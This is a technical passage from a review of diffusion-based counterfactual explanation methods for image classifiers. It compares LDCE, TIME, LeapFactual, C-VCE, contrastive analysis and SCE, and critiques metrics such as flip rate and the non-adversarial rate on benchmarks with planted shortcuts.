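Removing parts of a gradient also shapes the edit. Suppose a classifier that should detect smiles uses only a shortcut, and both features sit at the same location of the code. For normally distributed features, the matrix $A$ that described noising and denoising earlier also gives the two gradients here. If the true label depends only on the smile, the generator's class direction is $A(1,0)$. The target classifier's gradient has to pass back through the generator, so it is $A(0,1)$. The angle between them depends on the noise level and on how strongly the shortcut goes with smiling in the generator's training data:

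| Correlation of shortcut and smile | Little noise, $\bar\alpha = 0.99$ | $\bar\alpha = 0.64$ | Almost pure noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 85° | 22° | 6° |
| 0.5 | 89° | 66° | 37° |
| 0 | 90° | 90° | 90° |

With a threshold of 50 degrees, a shortcut such as make-up, with a correlation of 0.9, passes the filter while the code is noisy but fails near the end. A shortcut with no correlation, such as a hospital's scanner mark that appears in the classifier's training data but not in the generator's, never passes. In that case, the filter omits the kind of fault that an auditor is looking for.

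LDCE-cls may do better than LDCE-txt in this respect when the target is an ImageNet classifier, because its generator was trained on the same images as the classifier. For instance, the generator could have learned that pictures of granny smiths often carry watermarks. It would then add watermarks to a counterfactual if the classifier responded to them, whereas Stable Diffusion with a general prompt might not.

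The filter also keeps or discards the whole gradient at each location. When the gradient is 50 degrees from the generator's direction, its perpendicular part has 77 percent of the full length, and the filter keeps that part too. The filter can therefore let some adversarial noise through, and it completely removes a useful gradient that is mixed with a lot of noise.

LDCE's filter would also turn a gradient that contains no information partly toward the generator's class direction. Stable Diffusion's code has four numbers at each location, and a random direction in four dimensions lies within 50 degrees of a given one about 12 percent of the time. A 256 by 256 image has 1,024 locations, so the filter would keep a random gradient at roughly 124 of them, where it points approximately in the generator's class direction. LDCE then scales what is left to full strength. If all locations have equal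 weight, the filtered gradient has a cosine of about 0.27 with the generator's class direction, while the typical value for a random direction with this many dimensions is below 0.02.

LDCE could therefore, in principle, produce some features of the target class even with a classifier that has random weights. Väth and colleagues tested DVCE with such a classifier, and repeating the test on LDCE would show how much the effect matters in practice.

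### The price of the filter on ImageNet

Farid and colleagues edited 10,000 ImageNet images towards related classes, with an ordinary ResNet50 as the target:

| Method | Flip rate | FID | sFID | L1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVCE | 84.0% | 23.94 | 28.99 | 6,453 |
| LDCE without the filter | 98.4% | 21.70 | 27.10 | 12,337 |
| LDCE-cls | 83.1% | 14.03 | 19.25 | 12,375 |
| LDCE-txt | 84.4% | 21.0 | 26.5 | 11,577 |

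The class-conditional filter made the images much more realistic but lowered the flip rate by about 15 percentage points. The lost flips may have come from adversarial noise, which the filter is meant to remove, or from features that ResNet50 really uses but the generator does not associate with the class, in which case the filter hid them. The scores are compatible with either explanation, and both are probably partly true.

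LDCE-txt lost almost as many flips with hardly any gain in FID. This may be because Stable Diffusion's version of a class differs from ImageNet's, whereas the generator in LDCE-cls was trained on ImageNet photographs, and FID improves as images become more like those. The L1 distances are nearly twice DVCE's. Farid and colleagues attribute this to the decoder, which redraws fine detail across the whole image.

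The generator's weaknesses also affect the method's edits. Some edits distorted human faces and bodies, and others failed because the target class was too far from the original. Farid and colleagues expect problems in specialised fields such as biomedical imaging, and warn that social biases in a large generator may show up in the edits and mislead the viewer.

### Testing a suspicion on real photographs

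Farid and colleagues also used LDCE-txt to study pictures that ResNet50 misclassified, by editing each one towards its true class. Misclassified young bald eagles gained white heads, which suggested that the network fails on them because their heads have not yet turned white. Other edits suggested that it mistakes painted wooden spoons for maracas and confuses closed-toe sandals with running shoes.

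On their own, these edits are weak evidence about the classifier. Bald eagles in captioned photographs usually have white heads, so Stable Diffusion tends strongly to draw a white head whenever the edit moves towards "bald eagle". The filter requires some agreement with the classifier's gradient, but it doesn't establish that the head mattered more to the classifier than the rest of the bird. Farid and colleagues recommend generating several edits with different random seeds, which helps to find features that appear only by chance but wouldn't rule out an addition that the generator makes every time.

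They therefore tested the suspected errors without the generator. They first tried to synthesise test pictures with InstructPix2Pix, which edits images from written instructions, but it often failed to make the requested edits. They then collected 50 photographs from the internet for each suspected error. ResNet50 misclassified 88 percent of the young bald eagles, 74 percent of the painted wooden spoons and 48 percent of the closed-toe sandals. All three rates are well above a standard ResNet50's average error on ImageNet's test images, which is about a quarter.

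This check is stronger than a convincing edit because it could have failed. If ResNet50 had recognised most of the young eagles, the white head would have looked like an addition by the generator. No generator influenced the photographs, and 50 different birds are better evidence of the network's general behaviour than one edited picture.

The photographs confirm that the network fails on young eagles, but not that head color is the reason, because young eagles also differ from adults in their plumage and beaks. Painting only the head white in a photograph of a young eagle would isolate the effect of head color. The paper doesn't give error rates for adult eagles, plain spoons and open sandals, which would be the most natural comparison. The check also cannot find features that the edits omit, because it starts from features that someone has seen in an edit.

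Farid and colleagues then retrained the last layer of ResNet50 with 25 of the photographs for each error and tested it on the other 25. The error rates fell by 40, 32 and 16 percent, which probably means ten, eight and four fewer mistakes. The retraining is useful, but it adds little support for the explanation. Photographs of young eagles contain every feature of young eagles, so retraining on them would help even if the edit had pointed to the wrong feature.

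### TIME: a classifier known only by its labels

*Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2023) describes TIME, a method that, unlike LDCE, does not need the classifier's gradient. TIME works with any classifier that returns a label for an image, including commercial systems with hidden weights and medical systems whose owners fear that gradients could leak patient data.

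TIME adds new words to Stable Diffusion's vocabulary through textual inversion. A text-to-image model represents each word of a prompt as a vector of numbers, and textual inversion searches for a new vector that helps the model remove noise from a given set of pictures. TIME first learns a context word from all the classifier's training images, without labels, to represent the kind of picture the dataset contains. It then learns one word for each class, using only the images that the classifier assigns to that class.

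To edit a portrait, TIME adds noise with a reversible procedure while the prompt contains the word for the original class. It then removes the noise with the word for the target class. Let $\epsilon_{\text{old}}$ be the generator's noise prediction under the original prompt and $\epsilon_{\text{new}}$ its prediction under the target prompt. TIME combines them into

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{new}} + w\,\big(\epsilon_{\text{new}} - \epsilon_{\text{old}}\big),$$

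which pushes the picture towards one prompt and away from the other. The classifier has no influence on these steps. It labels the finished picture, and if the label has not changed, TIME tries again with more noise or a larger $w$.

On CelebA-HQ, TIME flipped the classifier's decision in 97.1 percent of the smile edits and 89.9 percent of the age edits. An edit took 45 seconds, compared with 62 for ACE and 163 for DiME. The smile edits were about as realistic as those of the gradient methods, but the age edits changed people more than theirs did. A face recognition network matched only 79.3 percent of TIME's age edits to the original person, compared with at least 95 percent for DiME and ACE.

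The experiments of Jeanneret and colleagues also show how much the flip rate depends on the generator. With 25 steps of noise and $w = 3$, TIME flipped the classifier's prediction for 30.1 percent of 1,000 portraits. With 35 steps and $w = 5$, it flipped 95.0 percent, but the similarity between the edited and original faces fell from 0.90 to 0.63. Replacing a generic description with the learned context word raised the flip rate from 73.9 to 92.9 percent. The context word contains no information about the classifier, so this gain came entirely from a better prior.

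On COUT, which measures whether the largest changes to an image also move the classifier's output, TIME scored 0.63 for smiles, compared with 0.55 to 0.59 for ACE and 0.34 for LDCE-txt. TIME achieved this without using gradients to find where the classifier was sensitive. A clear smile moves the output of any competent smile classifier, and COUT cannot distinguish such an edit from one shaped by the classifier.

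TIME had more difficulty with driving scenes, where the classifier decided whether a car should stop or move forward. It flipped the classifier's decision for 81.8 percent of the images but changed most of each scene. To turn "stop" into "forward", it removed red lights and added motion blur. Jeanneret and colleagues still consider such pictures useful for debugging, and it is plausible that the classifier uses red lights. But pictures labelled "forward" probably contain more motion blur on average, and the generator would learn this whether or not the classifier uses blur. Blurring a real photograph of a stopped scene would show whether the classifier responds to blur.

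### What labels can reveal

The two-feature classifier shows what TIME can learn at best. For normally distributed features, the average image labelled "smiling" differs from the average of the others in the direction $\Sigma w$, which is also the direction of the edit under the full covariance prior. The classifier that uses only the smile and the one that uses only make-up therefore again get nearly the same edit. At a correlation of 0.9, these two classifiers label about 14 percent of all images differently, and any difference between their class words has to come from those images.

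TIME learns the same words for any two classifiers that label every training image identically, even if one relies on the mouth and the other on the eyes. It can still reveal a shortcut that leads to many wrong labels. If a classifier labelled every face with lipstick "smiling", the images used to learn that word would include many unsmiling faces with lipstick, and the word would represent lipstick more than smiles. But an accurate classifier makes few such mistakes on its own training images, so TIME has few examples from which to learn a shortcut. Its pictures therefore show mainly what the images in a predicted class have in common.

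### LeapFactual: going past the learned boundary

Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LeapFactual*, also train on the classifier's labels, but they want the edit to go further than it must to change the classifier's answer. They distinguish the learned boundary, where the classifier's answer changes, from the true boundary, where the class itself changes. An edit that stops just past the learned boundary can be uninformative, such as a handwritten digit that the classifier calls a 6 although it lacks the features of a real 6. They call an edit *reliable* if the edited image also looks like a typical member of the target class.

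The method uses flow matching, which trains a network $v$ to move random codes to codes of real images. Training picks a random code $z_0$, the code $z_1$ of an image that the classifier assigns to class $c$, and a point $z$ on the straight line between them at a random time $t$. The network learns to predict the direction of travel by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert v(t, z, c) - (z_1 - z_0)\big\rVert^2.$$

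LeapFactual changes an image's code by repeating two small steps. It runs the network backwards with the current label, which removes information about that class, and then forwards with the target label, which adds information about the new one. Repeating these steps blends the two classes until the classifier gives the target label. In an optional second phase, called injection, the forward steps are slightly larger than the backward ones, so each repetition adds more of the target class even though the label has already changed.

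Cao and colleagues tested this on about 18,000 galaxy images in ten classes. They explained a weak classifier, trained on a fifth of the data, and had a strong one, trained on all of it, judge the results. The weak classifier had a test accuracy of about 81 percent and the strong one about 85 percent. The table gives the share of edits that each assigned to the target class, and the structural similarity to the original, where 1 means identical:

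| Injection steps | Weak classifier | Strong classifier | Similarity to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.2% | 47.4% | 0.86 |
| 5 | 94.4% | 66.2% | 0.83 |
| 15 | 96.0% | 79.0% | 0.78 |
| 25 | 96.1% | 81.7% | 0.74 |
| 35 | 95.5% | 81.4% | 0.71 |

Without injection, the strong classifier rejected about half of the edits that the weak one accepted. These edits are the most interesting for studying the weak classifier, because they contain changes that are enough for it but not for a better-trained network. Injection replaces most of them with images that both classifiers accept. The new images are better examples of the target galaxy but worse evidence about what the weak classifier requires.

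Cao and colleagues also used the edits as extra training data, labelled with the target class. Adding all the ordinary edits lowered the weak classifier's accuracy from 81.1 to 79.7 percent, while adding the reliable edits raised it to 82.4 percent. This confirms that injection brings the pictures closer to the true classes. But a picture that is useful for retraining a classifier may not be useful for explaining it. The ordinary edits harmed training because many of them recorded the weak classifier's mistakes.

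LeapFactual already produces a version of each edit before injection and one after, so comparing them requires no additional method. The first version shows what was enough to change the classifier's answer, and whatever injection adds was not needed for that change. This comparison is close to an undo test in reverse.

LeapFactual also makes the theoretical claim that the backward move discards exactly the information about the class and keeps everything else, such as a person's handwriting. In this framework, however, any feature that correlates with the label counts as information about the class. If smiling and make-up are correlated in the data, the backward move must remove both to produce a code from which the label cannot be predicted, and the forward move restores both. Even an ideal version of LeapFactual would therefore add make-up when it adds a smile.

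The method needs only labels, so it could also explain human judgements. Cao and colleagues used CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, in place of human annotators to sort generated portraits into "face" and "smiling face". Ten blending steps changed CLIP's label in 95.7 percent of cases.

### Concept switches with a mask from the classifier

In C-VCE, the method that Oueslati and colleagues tested on smiles and beards, the classifier's role is even narrower. Their diffusion model contains a concept layer, which predicts attributes such as "smiling" or "young" from the noisy code and passes them on to the rest of the network. To make an edit, C-VCE overwrites the predicted value of "smiling" with 1. The classifier under study supplies only a mask $M$, which equals 1 wherever its gradient exceeds a tenth of the largest value and 0 elsewhere. Let $\epsilon_{\text{new}}$ be the generator's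 noise prediction with the new attributes, and $\epsilon_{\text{back}}$ the noise that separates the current code from the code of the original image. The sampler then uses

$$\hat\epsilon = M \odot \epsilon_{\text{new}} + (1-M)\odot \epsilon_{\text{back}}.$$

The first term draws the new attribute inside the mask, and the second leads everything outside it back to the original.

The mask can show which parts of an image the classifier uses. If one smile classifier uses the mouth and another the eyes, their gradients should select different parts of the face for editing, and the two edits would differ. But the classifier doesn't determine what appears there. When Oueslati and colleagues changed women into men, their model removed the make-up and kept the long hair, because CelebA contains enough men with long hair. They state that the edits are "strictly driven by the statistical biases and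 attribute correlations" in the training data. A viewer who sees the make-up disappear learns about correlations in CelebA, but can only guess whether the classifier uses make-up.

Oueslati and colleagues describe the approach as building the classifier into the generator. Even if we therefore treat the concept layer as the model to explain, the picture gives no direct evidence of what input the layer needs to predict "smiling". Overwriting the layer's output bypasses its prediction, so the picture shows only what the generator produces for that concept.

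### Contrastive analysis: no classifier at all

The method of He and Gori doesn't use the classifier. It splits the StyleGAN2 code of each image into the sum of a common part, such as healthy brain anatomy, and a salient part, such as a tumour. During training, one auxiliary network learns to predict an image's group from the common part, and another learns to predict the salient part from the common part. The method learns to make both predictions fail. Swapping the salient parts of a healthy and a diseased brain then adds a tumour to the first and removes it from the second.

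They measured flip rates with a classifier that they had trained separately on real scans. Except for the last two rows, the methods in the table use information from a classifier:

| Method | Taken from the classifier | Flip rate, adding tumours | Flip rate, removing tumours |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | Gradient | 97.7% | 89.5% |
| DiME | Gradient | 94.7% | 74.1% |
| TIME | Labels | 38.9% | 34.1% |
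| SDXL, a text-to-image model fine-tuned on the scans | Nothing | 73.1% | 82.4% |
| Contrastive analysis | Nothing | 95.3% | 91.4% |

Contrastive analysis has the highest flip rate for removing tumours and the second highest for adding them, although it generates images without using the classifier. This is the clearest evidence in these papers that a high flip rate alone does not show faithfulness. A low rate does not show it either, since TIME's poor result probably has more to do with Stable Diffusion, which was trained on few brain scans, than with the classifier.

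He and Gori also show sequences in which the tumour appears gradually and the classifier's probability rises smoothly, which they take as a sign of a coherent explanation. Any classifier that responds to tumours could produce such a curve, including one that responds only to their brightness.

The pictures do explain the difference between two sets of images. If all the patients in a study came from one hospital and all the healthy volunteers from another, the salient part would include the look each hospital's scanner gives its images, whether or not any classifier relied on it. This could be a useful warning about the data.

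### Where the explanation ends

The two smile classifiers, one using the mouth and the other the eyes, also separate these methods. Suppose that both give the same label to every training image. The methods leave different amounts of room for their edits to differ:

| Method | What the classifier supplies | What can differ between the two edits |
|---|---|---|
| LDCE | Its gradient, wherever the generator agrees | Content and location |
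| C-VCE | A mask | Location |
| LeapFactual | Labels for training images and for each intermediate result | How far the edit goes |
| TIME | Labels for training images and for the finished edit | How much noise and guidance the edit needs |
| Contrastive analysis | Nothing | Nothing |

An image does not explain a classifier if replacing that classifier with another that has the same labels would leave the image unchanged. Contrastive analysis fails this test by design. TIME and LeapFactual fail it with respect to image content, because the classifier only affects when they stop. C-VCE is a borderline case, and LDCE passes in principle.

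It is less certain whether LDCE's edits depend on the target classifier. Farid and colleagues applied it to four networks, each on a different dataset (ImageNet, CelebA-HQ, pets and flowers), so we cannot tell from the published edits how much the edit to a given image would change with a different classifier.

Images past this point can still be good test inputs. The classifier had no influence on which tumours He and Gori's generator drew, so its predictions on these images independently test how well it detects tumours. It detected no tumour in nearly 5 percent of the images where the edit should have added one. A radiologist could judge for each of those scans whether the generator had drawn the tumour poorly or the classifier had missed a well-drawn one.

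## A benchmark with planted shortcuts

Most comparisons of counterfactual methods use classifiers that nobody fully understands, so researchers can't check whether an edit shows what the classifier uses. Planting a shortcut gives them some of that ground truth. They pick a feature unrelated to the task, make it correlate with the label in the training images, and train a classifier on those images. Since they know where the feature is in every image, they can check whether an edit changes it.

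Researchers who plant a shortcut can also check that the classifier learned it. They test it on four equally large groups of images, in which each class appears both with and without the shortcut. A classifier that uses only the shortcut gets two groups right and two wrong, so its accuracy is 50 percent, however well it does on images like those it trained on. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) reports 51.1 percent for a classifier with a planted background shortcut and 51.3 percent for one with a planted copyright tag. A hair-colour classifier whose training images showed few blond men reached 72.7 percent. It evidently uses hair colour to some extent, so it is less clear what a faithful edit should show.

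This line of work began with a naturally occurring shortcut. *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (Bender, Anders and colleagues, 2023) studied microscope images of rat ovarian follicles, which pathologists sort into "primordial" and "growing" by counting layers of cells. Growing follicles also tend to be larger. Heat maps suggested that a detection network was not using the cell layers, but did not show what it used instead. Counterfactual images for a classifier trained on the same kind of data changed the follicle's size.

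### Tagged faces, squares and tissue

Bender and colleagues tested their own method, the smooth counterfactual explorer (SCE), on three image sets with known shortcuts.

The first consists of CelebA portraits with a copyright tag in the bottom right corner. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes a later version in which the tag is usually bold on smiling portraits and faint on the others. The paper's heat maps show that a classifier sometimes ignores the mouth completely when the tag is bold.

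The second set, Square, is synthetic. Each image shows a small square at a random position on a plain background, and the task is to decide whether the square is bright or dark. The brightness of the background is the shortcut. The images differ only in four numbers (the two brightness values and the square's two coordinates), so the researchers know exactly what an edit has changed. The shortcut covers most of the picture, which makes the set a hard test for methods that keep edits small.

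The third set comes from Camelyon17, a collection of images of tissue with and without breast cancer. Bender and colleagues selected images so that the diagnosis was correlated with the hospital. Delzer and Bender note that one hospital's images look pinker and the other's more purple, so a classifier can learn the colour instead of the disease.

If a smile classifier relies on the tag, a faithful edit should change the tag and leave the mouth alone. These papers call such an edit a *false counterfactual*, because the person still isn't smiling, and call an edit that changes the mouth a *true counterfactual*. The terms can mislead, because the false counterfactual is the one that faithfully explains a classifier that uses the tag.

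### Repairing a classifier with its counterfactuals

False counterfactuals are also useful training images. *Counterfactual knowledge distillation* (CFKD), which the 2023 paper introduced, uses them to repair the classifier:

1. A counterfactual method edits each training image until the classifier changes its answer.
2. A teacher who knows the real task compares the edit with the original and decides whether the true class has changed.
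3. If it hasn't, the edited image joins the training data with its original label.
4. The classifier trains again on the enlarged set, and the cycle can repeat.

For instance, an unsmiling portrait whose tag has been made bold is added to the training data with the label "not smiling". The original training set had few such images, so the classifier could predict most labels correctly without using the mouth.

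In most of the experiments, the teacher is a second network trained on data without the planted correlation. On Square, Bender and colleagues also tried a human teacher, a teacher that only checks whether the edit falls inside the relevant region, and one that answers at random. The human and region-checking teachers improved the classifier, while the random one reduced its accuracy to chance. The improvement therefore depends on the teacher's knowledge, not just on having more images.

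With the network as teacher, CFKD reached the highest average accuracy over the four groups on four of five datasets, even though the competing repair methods received labels for the shortcut and CFKD did not. On the fifth, Camelyon17, one competitor reached 81.3 percent and CFKD 78.7. CFKD also works when the shortcut and the label always coincide in training, because the edits create the missing combinations.

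The edits made for repair in 2023 went further than needed to change the classifier's prediction. The search continued until the classifier was 80 percent confident in the target class, because training on images right at the decision boundary does little to move it. As with LeapFactual's injection, this makes the images more useful for training but weaker evidence of the smallest edit that would have changed the prediction.

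### Six measures

The SCE paper reports the flip rate and five other measures, which it calculates from successful edits or from the repaired classifier. The *non-adversarial rate* tests whether a flip carries over to a distilled copy, a new network that has learned to reproduce the original's outputs from a different random start:

$$\mathrm{NA} = \frac{\text{edits that flip both the classifier and its copy}}{\text{edits that flip the classifier}}$$

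Noise that exploits the exact weights of one network should fail on the copy, while a real change to the tag or the mouth should succeed.

The *dominant rate* tests whether the edits change the feature that matters more to the classifier:

$$\mathrm{DR} = \frac{R_{\text{actual}}}{R_{\text{true}}}$$

Here $R_{\text{true}}$ is how often the dominant feature outweighs its competitor, and $R_{\text{actual}}$ is how often the edits change the dominant feature. On Square, that feature is the background. The ratio exceeds 100 percent when the edits change the feature more often than they should, so a perfect score would be exactly 100 percent, although the paper treats higher values as better.

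The next two measures describe an edit by a list of feature changes $\Delta$, such as the four numbers of a Square image or 40 facial attributes estimated by a network:

$$\text{Sparsity} = 1 - \frac{\operatorname{avg}|\Delta|}{\max|\Delta|}, \qquad \text{Diversity} = 1 - \cos(\Delta_1, \Delta_2)$$

The average leaves out the largest change. Diversity compares two edits of the same image, and is 0 if both change the same features in the same proportions and 1 if they change entirely different features.

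Sparsity detects added changes poorly when the list of attributes is long. If an edit changes the smile and the make-up equally and leaves the other 38 attributes alone, one of the two counts as the largest change. The remaining 39 attributes change by an average of 1/39 of that amount, so the edit scores 97 percent. If the list contained only the smile and the make-up, the same edit would score 0.

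Finally, *gain* measures how much CFKD improves the classifier on test images without the planted correlation:

$$\text{Gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy after} - \text{accuracy before}}{\text{error before}}$$

An improvement from 50 to 85 percent accuracy removes 35 of 50 percentage points of error, which is a gain of 70 percent.

### How SCE makes an edit

SCE builds on ACE and adds three things: a smoothed copy of the classifier, a sparsity step inside the search, and a lock that forces later edits to differ from earlier ones. The procedure is as follows:

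1. Train the smoothed copy to reproduce the classifier's outputs.
2. Add noise to the current image, remove it with the diffusion model, and compute the copy's gradient on the result. Pass the gradient back through the denoising steps and move the image a little towards the target class.
3. Undo any change that repeats an earlier edit of the same image.
4. Restore the original pixels wherever the image has hardly changed. ACE does this once, at the end.
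5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the original classifier gives the desired answer.
6. Start again from the original image to look for a different edit, then group and rank the results from the whole dataset.

*SCE-LITE-HQ* (Zeid and Bender, 2026) trains the copy with a loss that has four terms. The first penalises differences from the original classifier's outputs. The second uses blends of two training images with correspondingly blended labels, so that the copy's output changes steadily between them. The third softens the labels, for example from 1 and 0 to 0.95 and 0.05, to discourage extreme confidence. The fourth uses adversarial examples. The copy also has smoother activation functions than the original.

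The adversarial examples make this copy partly a robust classifier, like the helper in DVCE. It should guide the search better than that helper because it is trained on the target classifier's outputs and can pick up the same shortcut. But SCE never uses the target's gradient. It uses the target's outputs to train the copy and to determine when to stop the search, so the edits in between depend on how well the copy has learned the features the target uses. If the target relies on the eyes and the copy reproduces its outputs using the mouth, SCE will edit the mouth.

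The lock addresses the problem that a classifier may use several features, while a single edit usually shows only one. For a hair-colour classifier, SCE's two edits changed hair colour and apparent gender, which suggests that changing either is enough to flip the classifier. For a smile classifier, one edit covered the mouth with heavy make-up and another outlined the face in black without touching the smile. Once the obvious change is locked, the search can return any other change that flips the classifier, so later edits may show minor or accidental sensitivities.

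### Results for four methods

On the tagged faces, with a ResNet-18 as the classifier, SCE led on every measure except the dominant rate. All values are percentages:

| Method | Non-adversarial rate | Gain | Flip rate | Dominant rate | Diversity | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCE | 100.0 | 69.6 | 94.0 | 81.7 | 30.9 | 72.5 |
| ACE | 55.9 | 37.8 | 34.0 | 70.0 | 1.8 | 29.3 |
| FastDiME | 14.8 | 8.25 | 57.5 | 86.6 | 0.1 | 7.85 |
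| DiME | 12.4 | 3.0 | 88.5 | 74.7 | 0.0 | 4.3 |

DiME's flip rate was nearly as high as SCE's, but seven out of eight of its flips did not carry over to the copy, and its edits barely helped repair the classifier. On ordinary CelebA portraits, 91 percent of DiME's smile flips did carry over, so an ordinary benchmark would have shown little of how badly the method does when the classifier uses a shortcut.

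The non-adversarial rate alone can also mislead, because it ignores failed attempts. On Square, ACE scored 100 percent, but it flipped only 3.4 percent of the images. Bender and colleagues count SCE first on five of six tests, which leaves out this result. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all attempts that flipped both the classifier and its copy:

| Test | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
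|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary faces, smile | 97% | 91% | 78% | 75% |
| Ordinary faces, blond hair | 41% | 59% | 39% | 89% |
| Tagged faces, ResNet-18 | 19% | 11% | 9% | 94% |
| Tagged faces, vision transformer | 32% | 14% | 8% | 42% |
| Square | 3% | 9% | 9% | 96% |
| Camelyon17 | 16% | 41% | 47% | 53% |

By this calculation, SCE comes last on ordinary smiles, the most common test in the field. It failed to flip the classifier's prediction for 19 percent of those portraits, while DiME and FastDiME flipped it for all of them. On Camelyon17, SCE leads only because all its flips carried over; its flip rate of 53 percent was the lowest of the four. Its advantage is also much smaller for the vision transformer, where its gain was 30.9 percent, compared with 16.0 percent for ACE.

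The clearest example of what a planted shortcut can reveal is Square, where the classifier relies mainly on the background. When DiME and FastDiME flipped the classifier's prediction, they almost never changed the background (their dominant rates were 0 and 7.4 percent). They left out the classifier's main feature, and no realism score or flip rate would have exposed this. SCE's dominant rate was 103.9 percent, close to the ideal.

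### Removing one part at a time

Bender and colleagues also removed parts of SCE one at a time and repeated the Square experiment:

| Version | Flip rate | Non-adversarial rate | Dominant rate | Sparsity | Diversity | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete SCE | 100.0 | 96.1 | 103.9 | 95.4 | 95.5 | 93.4 |
| Without the diffusion prior | 48.5 | 41.4 | 55.1 | 88.8 | 74.8 | 32.8 |
| Without the smoothed copy | 2.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 37.0 | 0.0 |
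| Without the sparsity step | 100.0 | 93.6 | 25.8 | 61.7 | 6.5 | 68.7 |
| Without the lock | 98.0 | 89.0 | 90.5 | 94.0 | 7.4 | 89.9 |

Removing the diffusion prior cut the non-adversarial rate from 96.1 to 41.4 percent, the gain from 93.4 to 32.8, and the dominant rate by almost half. So the prior made the edits more faithful by every measure relevant to faithfulness, including the two that don't depend on a copy. A prior can therefore help with both visibility and faithfulness, at least when searching without one mostly finds noise.

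Square is close to an ideal case for this. The background varies a great deal in the training images, so the prior should not suppress it, and the images contain no make-up or earrings that a generator could add. The result may not hold for a classifier that uses a rare feature, or for a generator such as Stable Diffusion, trained on very different images.

Without the smoothed copy, SCE flipped only 2 percent of the images, even with the diffusion prior in place. Its non-adversarial rate of 50 percent is therefore based on too few edits to mean much. ACE, which also has no smoothed copy, had nearly the same flip rate. Bender and colleagues attribute such failures to plateaus, where the classifier's output hardly changes and the gradient gives no useful direction. To turn a dark background bright, the search has to cross a wide range of brightness values, and a very confident classifier may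 respond only near the middle of that range. A generator can make the intermediate images look right, but it doesn't provide the direction the search needs.

SmoothGrad, which averages the original classifier's gradient over noisy versions of the image, is an alternative to the smoothed copy. Zeid and Bender compared several sources of gradients for changing hair colour, with Stable Diffusion 3 as the generator. The non-adversarial rate was 44.4 percent with the classifier's raw gradient, 80.0 percent with SmoothGrad and 86.7 percent with the smoothed copy. SmoothGrad achieves most of the improvement without a second model, so all the guidance still comes from the classifier under study. However, it flipped the judging copy in 56 percent of all attempts, compared with 72 percent for the smoothed copy.

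### What the non-adversarial rate misses

The non-adversarial rate detects noise that changes the output of only one network, but it doesn't detect prior-driven changes. If a classifier uses only the smile and the generator adds make-up, a copy of the classifier still gives the same answer, because it also relies on the smile. Replacing the whole portrait with a photograph of a different, smiling person would also pass, although it wouldn't explain the classifier's decision.

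The ablation provides some evidence for this. Without the sparsity step, sparsity fell from 95.4 to 61.7 percent and the dominant rate from 103.9 to 25.8, so the edits changed much more than the background. The non-adversarial rate fell only from 96.1 to 93.6, so the two versions would seem about equally faithful by that rate alone.

Zeid and Bender's high-resolution edits raise the same problem outside synthetic data. Some of their edits that changed hair to blond also made the eyes blue, and they conclude that their method had found a shortcut in the classifier. But blue eyes and blond hair often appear together in photographs, so Stable Diffusion 3 could have added the blue eyes by itself. A copy of the classifier would assign the edited image to the target class in either case. Restoring the original eye colour and running the classifier again would better test whether it uses eye colour.

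The rate can also count a faithful edit as adversarial, as it could for the classifier that weights faint pixel noise five times as heavily as the mouth. Training a copy on adversarial examples would make the copy less sensitive to noise, so an edit that correctly exposes the original's main sensitivity would fail on the copy. Bender and colleagues intend this, since their definition of fidelity excludes such changes, but someone auditing the classifier's security would be wrong to dismiss the edit as adversarial.

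The choice of copy may also favour SCE. Zeid and Bender state that they train their judge in a similar way to the smoothed copy that guides their method. SCE and its successor therefore follow the gradient of one smoothed copy and are scored by another, while DiME and ACE follow the original classifier. This probably does not fully explain the large gaps on the tagged faces, since SCE also had the highest gain there. A fairer judge would be a copy with a different architecture and no smoothing.

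### Equal accuracy, different boundaries

A copy that agrees with the original on nearly every image can still have a different decision boundary. Suppose unsmiling mouths have the value −1 and smiling mouths +1. A classifier with its boundary at −0.5 and another with its boundary at +0.5 would both always be right. An edit that moves an unsmiling mouth from −1 to −0.4 flips the first classifier but not the second. The non-adversarial rate would count this edit as adversarial, even though it changes only the mouth and contains no noise.

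Such differences are common in practice. In *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026) kept pretrained networks fixed and trained a simple linear classifier on each network's features. Starting from each example, they searched for a nearby point in feature space that would change the classifier's answer, with the same number of steps and the same maximum distance for all networks. On handwritten digits, a ResNet50 and a vision transformer differed by 1 percentage point in accuracy but by 65 points in how often the search succeeded.

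Part of that gap could come from the set-up, because a fixed distance may be large in one network's feature space and small in another's. When Gemou and colleagues varied the search settings, the ranking of models stayed broadly the same, although the distance limit affected it more than the optimiser did. A second experiment avoids this problem by keeping the features fixed and retraining only the linear classifier. For chest X-rays with ResNet50 features, accuracy varied by 2 points between training runs and the success rate by 22. For digits with transformer features, accuracy varied by 1 point and the success rate by 22.

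They explain much of the variation by two quantities. One is the estimated distance to the boundary,

$$d(z) \approx \frac{|g(z)|}{\lVert\nabla g(z)\rVert},$$

where $z$ is the image's position in feature space and $g$ is the difference between the scores of the two most likely classes. The other is the distance to the nearest training examples of the target class. The search succeeds more often when both are small. Crossing the boundary far from any real example still changes the answer, but it may lead to a point that corresponds to no sensible image.

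The experiments used fixed networks and searched among features instead of images, so the exact numbers probably don't apply to SCE or DiME. The results still suggest caution in comparing flip rates between papers, because even retraining the same kind of classifier can change the rate considerably. One remedy for the non-adversarial rate would be to continue each edit somewhat past the original classifier's boundary before testing it on the copy. A real change to the mouth should then flip the copy's prediction too, while noise tailored to the original's weights should still fail to do so.

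### What gain adds, and how stable it is

Gain detects one kind of addition that the non-adversarial rate misses. If a classifier uses only the tag but the generator adds a smile whenever the tag becomes bold, the teacher will accept the edit as a true counterfactual because the person is now smiling. The image then adds nothing new to the training data, and the repair fails. An irrelevant addition such as earrings doesn't cause this failure, since the edited portrait still shows an unsmiling person with a bold tag.

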